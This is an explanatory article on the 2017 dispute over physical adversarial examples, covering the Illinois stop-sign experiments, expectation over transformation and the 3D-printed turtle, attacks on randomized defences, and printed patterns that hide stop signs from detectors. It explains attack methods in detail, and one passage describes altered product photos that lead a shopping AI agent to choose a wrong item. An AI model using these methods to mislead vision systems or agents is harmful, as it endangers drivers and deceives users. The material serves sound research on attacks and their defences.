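# "No Need to Worry" and the 3D-Printed Turtle: the 2017 Dispute over Physical Adversarial Examples

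## Background and the Illinois stop-sign experiments

In July 2017 two groups of researchers disagreed publicly about whether altering a road sign could make a self-driving car's vision software misread it. On 12 July Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). They had altered pictures of stop signs to fool a neural network, printed them, and found that the alterations mostly stopped working once the camera moved. Five days later Anish Athalye (2017) responded for the AI company OpenAI in *Robust adversarial inputs*, which showed a picture of a kitten that a network labelled a computer at many sizes and angles. That autumn *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), presented a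 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled a rifle from most viewpoints.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, while a person still recognises the original. The alteration is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that almost invisible changes to a photograph could change a network's label for it. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They also found that an image built to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still defines "adversarial example" in much the same way. A physical adversarial example is a printed or manufactured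 object that fools a model through a camera.

The dispute involved both classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. A car needs a detector because its camera captures the whole road scene, not just the sign. The Illinois group tested a detector called YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*. The original version divides an image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, the network predicts two boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence score, and a probability for each of 20 kinds of object. The software multiplies the confidences by the probabilities and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. NIST considers detectors harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the labelling in many boxes of different sizes.

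The cheapest of the attacks in the Illinois tests is the fast sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, *ε*.

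Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small steps work. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* pixels and the weights have an average size of *m*, the perturbation shifts the total by *εmn*. Because this shift grows with the number of pixels, and images have many, it can be large even though no pixel changes by more than *ε*. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

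The iterative method repeats the fast step many times at a small size and, after each step, clips every pixel to within *ε* of its original value. The L-BFGS method, named after an optimization routine, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. All three are white-box attacks, in which the attacker needs full access to the target model and its gradients. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, building the example on one model and trying it on another.

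### Printed images before 2017

In early work on these attacks, researchers fed the altered images to the model as files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed each pixel's brightness by at most 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which looks like faint noise. In a test of the fast method at the maximum perturbation, using 102 randomly chosen images, the classifier's first choice was right for 79.8% of the clean photographs and 36.4% of the altered ones.

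Kurakin and his co-authors introduced the destruction rate to measure how often printing and photographing an altered image defeats the attack. It counts only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and gives the share of those altered images that the model labels correctly again after printing and photographing. At the largest perturbation, the rate was 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the basic iterative method, and 72.2% for a variant of the iterative method that steers the network towards the label it assigns the lowest probability. The researchers attributed the better survival of the fast method, the crudest of the three, to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations, which a printer and a lens easily blur away.

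Their set-up barely tested the effects of distance and viewing angle. The photographer pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and software then used QR codes in the corners to crop each picture and warp it back to the size and shape of the original file. This removed most of the variation in distance and angle before the picture reached the classifier. They also did not try to make the perturbations more robust. They described their success rates as a lower bound and expected later attacks to do better by modelling the camera while constructing the example. They pointed to a face-recognition attack from the same year, printed on eyeglass frames, whose creators had already taken extra steps of this sort.

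### Stop signs at two distances

The Illinois group studied how distance and angle affect adversarial perturbations. A camera on a moving car records a sign at many sizes as the car approaches, and the group suspected that a perturbation tuned to one size would fail at the others.

The Illinois group collected 180 photographs of stop signs and attacked two models, a pretrained YOLO detector and a road-sign classifier they trained separately, using the fast sign, iterative and L-BFGS methods. They deliberately used very large perturbations. The fast sign method changed every pixel by 51 of 255 levels, more than three times the maximum that Kurakin and his co-authors had set. The group mentioned that smaller perturbations, whose results they left out, had worked even less well in the physical world. They printed clean and altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and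 ran YOLO on the photographs.

For the iterative attack on the detector, the results were these:

| Distance | Clean signs detected | Altered signs detected | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 32% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 86% |

The attack clearly worked at half a metre, where YOLO found fewer than half as many altered signs as clean ones, but the difference had disappeared at a metre and a half. The group took the sharp increase in the destruction rate as evidence that the adversarial effect fades with distance.

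The jump is less impressive given how few clean signs YOLO detected at 1.5 m. The published rates fit a count restricted to signs whose clean print YOLO detected at the same distance. Per hundred signs, that gives 21 altered signs detected out of 65 at 0.5 m and 24 out of 28 at 1.5 m. The number of altered signs detected barely changed, while the number of clean signs detected fell by more than half. The perturbation may have weakened at 1.5 m, or the few signs YOLO could still detect there may have been the easiest ones, whose altered versions it also detected at 0.5 m. The overall percentages cannot separate these explanations, but tracking the same signs across both distances would.

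YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so the results at that distance are a poor measure of how much harm an attack does. The Illinois researchers acknowledged that the detector has difficulty with small stop signs whether or not anyone has tampered with them, and Redmon and his co-authors had reported trouble with small objects when they introduced YOLO. An A4 print is much smaller than a road sign.

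In one exception, signs made by attacking the classifier with the fast sign method fooled YOLO more effectively at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. The group attributed this to the coarser patterns that attacks on the classifier produced, which a camera can still resolve from farther away. The sample was small (the destruction rate at 1.5 m is consistent with two recoveries out of nine), so the figure deserves little weight. But if the distance at which a perturbation works depends on how coarse its pattern is, an attacker can design one to work at a chosen distance.

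The classifier results are also limited because, according to the table's caption, the experiments used YOLO to evaluate every sign, including those built to fool the classifier. Those rows therefore measure how well an attack transfers from a classifier to a detector of quite different design. They do not show whether the classifier itself would have recovered at a new distance, which was the most direct follow-up question to the 2016 work.

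### The drive and the majority vote

The group then tested the signs outdoors. They printed clean and altered versions of three stop-sign pictures on 34-by-44-inch posters, cut them out and fixed them one at a time over a real stop sign. They drove a Lincoln MKZ towards the sign several times, with a webcam on the windscreen connected to a computer in the car that ran YOLO and recorded two frames a second.

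YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one approach to an altered sign, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the rest, and the authors thought low resolution and ordinary detector error were a more likely cause than the alteration. Otherwise the altered and clean prints gave similar results. YOLO detected a real stop sign, which is larger and more reflective, from farther away than either kind of print.

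This is the part of the study closest to actual driving. It shows that these signs did not fool this detector, but it is weak evidence for any broader claim. At 30 km/h a car covers about four metres between frames at that rate, so each approach yields only a few pictures at any given range. "No Need to Worry" also suggests that the sign left the camera's view before the car came close enough for the perturbation to register. If that is right, the result is narrower still, because the drive tested the patterns only at distances where they were too fine for the camera to pick up.

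The group tested the effect of angle only in a small laboratory experiment. They printed a clean stop sign and a version altered with the fast sign method, and YOLO recognised both from 20 cm to 2 m. With the camera about 20 cm away, however, YOLO consistently labelled the altered sign a toilet from one angle, while it still labelled the clean sign a stop sign. The group called the experiment simple and said that the effect of angle still needed a proper study.

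From these observations, the group argued that a car could store the detector's output for the last several frames and accept that a stop sign was ahead if the detector had found one in more than half of them. A perturbation that works only within a narrow band of distances would spoil too few frames to change the result. The group also expected the vote to start with many correct frames once the sign was large enough to detect, because attacks are weaker from far away.

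A vote cancels errors that come and go from frame to frame, but not errors that persist, and the group remarked elsewhere in the paper that detector mistakes are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". The vote therefore protects against an attack only if no perturbation works over most of the approach. The coarse pattern that did better at 1.5 m was already an awkward case, since it would spoil the early frames on which the vote was supposed to rely. A vote also needs a detector that finds clean signs more often than not, and at 28% it would have missed clean signs too. The drive did not directly test the scheme, because the group reported YOLO's frame-by-frame results and not what a voting system would have decided.

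### How hard the attacks tried

A failed attack is informative only to the extent that the attacker made a serious attempt, and the Illinois attack on YOLO had a weakness. It tried to change the detector's box coordinates, confidence scores and the probabilities of every class all at once. An attacker can hide a stop sign without changing the predicted width of a box or the probability of a dog. In the original YOLO layout, any one class accounts for 49 of the 1,470 output numbers. The paper acknowledged that much of the optimization went toward unrelated objectives, which probably made the examples weaker. The researchers planned to target the stop-sign confidence alone in later work.

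The fast sign method was also a fairly weak attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that its inventors designed it for speed, not to find the best perturbation. But Kurakin and his co-authors had found it the most durable of their methods once the images were printed, and the Illinois group used a far larger perturbation than they had. Lack of strength was therefore probably not the attack's main shortcoming.

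The experiments did not try to make a perturbation work from more than one view. Each of the three methods optimizes against a single digital image. None of them accounts for the changes in scale, tilt and blur that the printed sign will undergo, so nothing in the procedure favors a pattern that survives them. The experiments showed that standard attacks do not automatically produce perturbations that are robust to viewpoint, but they could not show that this robustness was impossible for an attacker who optimized for it.

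### A broad title and a narrower claim

Much of the reaction was to the words "NO need to worry" in the title. The abstract is narrower, covering only "current constructions", which the group's experiments suggested fail to stop a detector on a moving vehicle from finding the sign. In the conclusion, the group wrote only that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". They left open whether one can "construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". They expected a method for doing so to reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns internally, but if it could not be done, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical effect.

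The broad reading still persisted. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey published in January 2018, attributed to the group the view that such attacks are "not a concern" for the detectors in self-driving cars, because viewing conditions change as the car moves. By then, members of the group had produced evidence against that reading. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, described patterns that fooled YOLO and a second detector.

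The first outside reactions came within days, in a 17 July article on the news site Quartz. Ian Goodfellow, by then at Google, concluded from the same results that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. The large fall at close range, from 65% to 29%, supports his conclusion. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, a frequent co-author of Goodfellow's, agreed, and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably craft a pattern to work at different angles from the start. Athalye told Quartz that the OpenAI researchers had reproduced the Illinois result "in a sense" before asking whether a determined attacker could get round it.

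Forsyth did not defend the title. The paper was only a beginning, Forsyth said, and had examined the small question of whether straightforward, traditional adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars. "The correct conclusion is 'more research is needed,'" Forsyth said.

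## Expectation over transformation and the 3D-printed turtle

OpenAI began its reply to the Illinois paper, a post of 17 July 2017, by agreeing with the paper. In the post, Athalye showed a photograph of a tabby cat, altered by standard methods so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Zooming in by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so the zoom shifted the edges by less than a pixel.

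Athalye drew a different conclusion from this. An attacker could produce a robust example by making robustness part of the objective, and the post demonstrated this with flat pictures such as the printed kitten.

Accounts often merge this post with the turtle, which came three months later. On 24 July, Athalye and Ilya Sutskever released the first version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which covered only flat images. The turtle appeared in the second version, dated 30 October and credited to Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok. The final version came out in July 2018 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

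### Optimizing over many views

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image *x′*, close to the original *x*, that makes the network as confident as possible in a label the attacker has chosen, *y*ₐ:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_a \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single view with an average. The attacker first chooses a distribution *T* of transformations *t*, such as random rotations, zooms and changes of brightness. The network sees *t*(*x′*) instead of *x′*, and the attack maximizes the average result:

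$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_a \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The constraint changes too. The distance *d* now compares the two images after the transformation, as a viewer would see them. In practice, Athalye and his co-authors turned the constraint into a penalty and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[-\log P(y_a \mid t(x')) + \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

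LAB codes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to a person. The number *λ* sets how much effectiveness the attack gives up to stay inconspicuous. The logarithm heavily penalises any view in which the target label has almost no probability. This pushes the attack to work across the whole range of views, although it can still fail on some.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attack estimates it. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a few random samples are enough to give a usable direction for changing the picture. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye draws ten random rotations of a cat picture at each step, averages their gradients, adjusts the picture and clips it to the permitted range. He repeats this 300 times with fresh rotations. An ordinary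 adversarial example that the classifier labels guacamole loses that label when rotated by 22.5 degrees, while the EOT example keeps it. The comparison somewhat favors EOT, because Athalye allows each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255 in the robust picture but only 2 in the ordinary one.

For a solid object, the attacker changes the colours of the surface, called the texture, and leaves the shape alone. The transformation is then the whole process of rendering the object from some camera position. A 3D renderer is a complicated program, but once the position is fixed, each pixel of the picture takes its colour from known places on the texture. The picture is therefore a linear function of the texture:

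$$t(x) = M_t x + b_t$$

Here *M*ₜ is a large matrix, mostly zeros, that maps texture to pixels, and *b*ₜ is the background. The group used a standard renderer to compute this matrix for each sampled position. The gradient passes back from the picture to the texture through the same matrix, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate the renderer.

### A four-pixel illustration

An invented example shows why a different pattern can score best on average. An attacker may raise or lower each pixel in a strip of four by one unit. At full size, the score for the wrong class has weights (2, −0.5, 0.5, −2). From farther away, the camera averages each neighbouring pair, leaving two pixels, and the score has weights (2, −2).

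| Pattern | Score at full size | Score after averaging | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Given only the full-size view, the fast sign method copies the signs of the weights, which produces the first pattern. That pattern is the best possible choice at full size, but it has no effect in the distant view because each pair of neighbouring pixels cancels out. EOT instead averages the gradients from the two views. In terms of the original four pixels, the distant view has weights (1, 1, −1, −1), because each pixel contributes half of its pair's value. Averaging these with the full-size weights gives (1.5, 0.25, −0.25, −1.5), whose signs are the second pattern.

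The winning pattern is coarser, which fits the Illinois group's observation that coarse patterns did better at 1.5 m. But at full size it scores 3 instead of 5, so an attacker who needs a score of 5 there must make the perturbation two-thirds stronger. The published paper describes the same trade-off for real images, where a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. An example that only has to work under rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also work under shifts and rescaling.

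### Results on flat images and simulated objects

The July version of the paper compared three kinds of attack at zooms from 1x to 5x: one optimized for a single view, one optimized for a fixed set of zooms, and EOT, which draws new zooms at every step. The single-view image failed almost as soon as the zoom changed, while the EOT image kept its false label over the range. Drawing new zooms also keeps a perturbation from fitting only a fixed set of views and failing at those in between.

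A larger test used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with a randomly chosen target label. Athalye and colleagues applied 1,000 new random transformations to each finished adversarial example, combining zoom, rotation, shifts, brightness and noise. Adversariality, the share of an image's views that received the target label, averaged 96.4% across the images, with a low of 80.1%. By comparison, the network labeled the original images correctly in only 70.0% of such views.

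Simulated 3D objects were harder. In the October version, five models with 20 random targets each gave a mean adversariality of 84.0%, and the final version reports 83.4% over 200 objects. The average includes some complete failures, such as an object in the October version that never received its target label in 100 views. For one turtle whose target was a breed of dog, the network gave that breed probabilities of 1%, 6%, 21% and 84% in four sample views. Even so, the network rarely recognised the altered objects, labelling them correctly only 1.7% of the time in the October version.

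### The turtle and the baseball

For a printed object to fool the classifier, the group also had to allow for lighting, camera noise and the printer's inaccurate colours, which they modelled roughly as further random transformations. For example, brightness could halve or double, and each colour channel could be up to 30% too strong or too weak. They then ordered a turtle and a baseball from a commercial colour 3D-printing service and took 100 photographs of each from various positions.

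| Printed object | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give an altered object the target label, it often gave a related one, such as revolver or holster for the turtle and coffee for the baseball.

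The popular version of this result claims more than the data show. In its announcement of 31 October, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix, the research group behind the turtle, described the turtle as "classified at every viewpoint" as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". A caption in the October paper used the same phrase for the turtle. But by the paper's count, 18 turtle photographs did not get the rifle label and 41 baseball photographs did not get the espresso label. The network gave some wrong label to 98% of the turtle photographs, which is the more relevant figure for someone worried about a network missing an object, and the rifle label to 82%, which is more relevant to someone worried about an attacker choosing the label. The researchers took the photographs while walking round the object and moving it about,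 so neither figure is an estimate for a random viewpoint.

### How much of the Illinois question this answered

The Illinois group had asked whether anyone could construct an example that worked under many or most viewing conditions. The turtle showed that this was possible for a classifier. It also showed that a change of viewpoint does not protect a network by itself, since EOT can include that change in the optimization.

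The turtle is much weaker evidence about a car approaching a sign. The attack was white-box, every test used the same ImageNet classifier, and none involved a detector or a vehicle. The 3D work varied rotation thoroughly but distance very little. The simulated camera stood between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the objects, so their apparent size varied by only about a fifth. The Illinois group had tripled the distance from one indoor test to the other, and a real approach covers a far wider range. In the flat-image test, zoom ran from 0.9 to 1.4. The 1x-to-5x comparison came closest to the Illinois concern about scale, but it enlarged a flat picture with no road scene around it.

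EOT also does not guarantee success from any particular view, even inside the chosen range, because it maximizes an average over that range. It gives no guarantee outside the range either. For some ranges, no perturbation can work. For example, none survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with random noise.

In the October paper, Athalye and colleagues claimed more than this evidence supported, writing that they "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world". They summarised the Illinois paper as claiming that such examples are not a practical concern, which matched its title better than its conclusion. The abstract of the ICML version makes the more careful claim that the results demonstrate the existence of 3D adversarial objects in the physical world.

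### Defences that transform the input at random

If a slight zoom stops an ordinary adversarial example from working, a defender might randomly resize or crop every image before classifying it. Several groups proposed defences of this kind in 2017. Athalye and colleagues had already argued, in a short workshop version of their paper that year, that noise, scaling, rotation and shifts do not effectively defend a network. An attacker can sample random transformations and average over them, whether they come from a moving camera or from the defender's software.

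*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tried this on a network that labels every pixel of a street or household scene. Averaging gradients over ten random transformations eliminated the defence's benefit.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran a broader test on nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference, all of which their creators had presented as robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the network's errors in place but made them hard to find by following a gradient. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

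Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to attack defences that hid the gradient behind randomness. One such defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame. Its creators had tested it with attacks on small fixed sets of these patterns and ruled out a larger attack as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its few patterns. They reduced accuracy to 0.0% by sampling from the full distribution, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

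The attack on a second defence needed another method as well as EOT. The defence included five transformations, among them cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean pictures. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attackers ran the real compression on the forward pass and computed the gradient on the backward pass as if compression had left the image unchanged. They named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Transformations that were both random and non-differentiable required both methods. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the strongest version of the defence.

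These results show that a defence tested only against single-view attacks has not been tested seriously. They do not establish that a printed object would beat the same defences, because the attackers submitted files directly to the network.

### EOT in recent evaluations

Researchers now routinely use EOT to test randomized defences. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) includes it among its checks for overestimated robustness, and *TARO* (2026) averages 20 samples when attacking its own new defence. EOT also works without gradients. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker who can only query the model averages its outputs over several identical queries. This attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomized defence, but considerably less often against the one the paper proposes.

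Simple transformations still do badly as defences. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and BaRT, which applies a barrage of random transformations, left two classifiers with less than 10% accuracy when the attacker took the defence into account. Its own defence kept more than 50%. Figures from a defence's creators deserve caution, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The defence they examined combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was 62% under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, and 11% under a tailored attack. Adding EOT to the attack accounted for only about five points of that drop. Removing an unusual voting step while constructing the examples accounted for more.

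Diffusion purifiers are a harder case. They add noise to an image and then use an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended testing them with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, combined with EOT. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites later evidence that this combination is more effective than AutoAttack, but still reports AutoAttack results to allow comparison with other kinds of defence.

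Researchers now dispute whether EOT is a strong enough attack against purifiers. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured a purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 71.9% under the plain gradient attack and 59.3% with EOT. When they fixed the random noise, so that the attacker faced the same purifier used in the test, accuracy was 23.7%. They argue that EOT finds a perturbation that works on average across many draws of noise, whereas the defence uses a single draw that may behave very differently.

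Fixing the noise gives the attacker an advantage over the one in *Obfuscated Gradients*, who knew the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn. A purifier in use would draw fresh noise, so 59.3% may be closer to the result of a single attempt. But an attacker can often try again. If an image fools the system on 40% of draws, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* both criticise evaluations that run the purifier only once per image. *DiffHammer* also found that averaging over all draws can weaken the attack, and instead concentrated on the draws that were easiest to exploit.

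The dispute is harder to settle because attacks can require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on one purifier took two days on two A100 processors, even though the defence was a weakened version with only nine diffusion steps.

The same methods now apply to AI agents that read web pages. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a shop page with five products and altered the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent would choose it. They optimized the alterations to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages, and on 8.3% once the attacker optimized against that defence. With a diffusion purifier, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and with a stronger setting of the purifier it fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%.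 Lin and colleagues treat the purifier figures as upper bounds on accuracy because the attack averaged only two draws of noise per step, while Zhang and colleagues had seen gains from many more samples, up to about 100.

Their tests also show how much an attack's success depends on the range of conditions the attacker simulates. On photographs containing text, they defended the agent with JPEG compression at quality 20, where lower numbers mean coarser compression. Attacks that had simulated only qualities from 60 to 95 left the agent with 70.6% accuracy. Adding an attack that had simulated qualities down to 10 reduced accuracy to 58.5%.

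## Tests on stop-sign detectors

The turtle fooled a classifier, but a car needs a detector to find stop signs, and detectors are harder to fool. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues explained in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that the object in a classifier's picture is usually centred and about the same size, so an attacker only has to change its label. A detector has to find signs of any size anywhere in the scene, and it can use the surroundings to do so. The detector YOLO v2 predicts 1,805 boxes for each image, and an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to keep the sign's score below the detection threshold in all of them.

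Faster R-CNN, the other detector in these tests, works in two stages. The first proposes regions that might contain an object, and the second labels each region and adjusts its box. Several overlapping regions can cover the same sign, and an attack has to make the second stage mislabel all of them.

### Altered signs that fooled classifiers

Before the end of July 2017, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) presented stop signs that a road-sign classifier labelled as 45 mph speed limits. One was a full-size poster that covered the real sign. The others were real signs with stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art. The researchers photographed each from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre. The classifier labelled the poster and the abstract-art sign as speed limits from all 15 positions,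 and the graffiti sign from 10. Four of the five positions where the graffiti did not produce that label were at the shortest distance.

The group also drove towards the signs at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, filmed them with a phone on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 100% of those frames with the poster and 84.8% with the abstract art. The classifier labelled a clean sign correctly in every frame.

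In both tests, however, the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, so the classifier never had to find the sign. The July paper left attacks on detectors to future work but concluded that the results raised immediate safety concerns wherever neural networks control cars.

### The Illinois reply

In October the Illinois group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the July paper, including full-resolution videos that Evtimov and his co-authors supplied. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the posters and the stickered signs about as well as real ones. The group gave no frame counts and considered the effects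 too strong to need significance tests.

They first explained that cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it to a standard size makes a distant sign look almost the same as a near one, apart from lost detail, and removes much of the effect of a slanted view. The pattern's success against the classifier from 5 to 40 feet was therefore poor evidence that it was robust to distance. The classifier's small input also made the attack easier, because there were fewer pixels to overcome. The group estimated that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels.

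Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. Accuracy is usually measured by dividing the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and a score of 0.5 commonly counts as a correct detection. A box of the right size can be off by a third of the sign's width and still score 0.5. An adversarial pattern would have to work despite such shifts. It would also have to work despite the sign's surroundings, which close cropping had removed, because YOLO uses pixels outside a box when it labels what is inside.

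More generally, the July result puzzled the group because a pattern that works across two angles and a range of distances implies that the network's errors line up over all those views, and the group saw no good reason for that. Close cropping seemed to them the simpler explanation. Athalye's kitten picture, which their paper discussed, already counted against this argument. The errors needed to line up only for the one pattern the optimizer found.

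The other arguments were sound, but the experiment was a transfer attack. Evtimov and his co-authors had built their signs to fool a small classifier, and in the test those signs did not also fool two large detectors. The experiment could not show what would happen if someone attacked a detector directly. The Illinois group acknowledged this, claiming only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. They wrote of patterns that could fool one over a wide range of views, "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

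Evtimov and colleagues later acknowledged the manual cropping and repeated the abstract-art test with random crops that contained most or all of the sign. The classifier gave the speed-limit label in 70% of cases, down from 100%, and any wrong label in 90%. Imprecise cropping weakened the attack but did not defeat it. The retest did not address scale, because every crop still ended up the same size.

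### Large perturbations against Faster R-CNN

Three of the four researchers who made the October claim helped to overturn it about two months later. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, published in December 2017, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 videos to search for a single pattern that would hide the sign from Faster R-CNN in every frame, five to decide when to end the search, and five to test the result.

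A tiny change could hide a sign in one image, but a pattern that worked across many frames had to change the sign's appearance drastically. The group made three such patterns, one much more extreme than the others. When they added the patterns to the video frames digitally, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames with one of the milder patterns, 10 of 110 with the other, and 1 of 40 with the extreme one. They then printed the patterns, stuck them over a real stop sign and drove past.

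| Printed pattern | Altered sign detected | Nearby real sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First milder pattern | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second milder pattern | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme pattern | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the extreme pattern clearly worked once printed. The milder patterns, which had almost always succeeded digitally, made little or no difference. YOLO, which the group had not attacked directly, detected the sign with the extreme pattern in about half of the frames, but the paper gives no YOLO results for the clean sign.

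The totals for the extreme pattern conceal large differences between conditions:

| Condition | Extreme pattern detected | Real sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trees behind the sign | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) |
| Sky behind the sign | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium distance | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

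The altered signs were 30 inches across, while the real ones were only 20. Smaller signs are harder to detect from far away, so the comparison probably understates how well the extreme pattern worked at a distance. For the same reason, the first milder sign's higher detection rate is not evidence that the alteration made it easier to detect.

In one set of frames, with the brighter version of the sign against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in only 2 of 37 far and medium frames, so those frames can't be used to judge the attack. With those frames excluded, it detected the real sign in 86 of 99 far and medium frames and the extreme pattern in 22 of 99. The effect was strong but had mostly disappeared by the time the car was close.

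Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected in *ShapeShifter* that the sign contrasted so little with its background that even people would struggle to see it. Lu and his co-authors had also suggested that the trees might have helped. The objection is fair for the 17% figure, though Faster R-CNN easily detected a real sign in front of the same trees.

Lu and colleagues also tried two simple defences: shrinking the image to half its resolution and enlarging it again, and applying a smoothing filter that removes fine detail. Against the single-image attack, both raised detection from 0 to 10 of 10 images. They did almost nothing against the patterns that worked across views. Detections of the printed extreme sign went from 78 to 72 with the first defence and to 85 with the second. Lu and colleagues suspected that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any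 smoothing disturbs, while large ones contain shapes that the network classifies as something else.

They could not get the same effect with patterns confined to a small area of the sign. Such patterns occasionally hid the sign in digital tests at long range, but never at medium or close range. They concluded that a detector's box-prediction step acts as a kind of natural defence.

### Posters and stickers against YOLO

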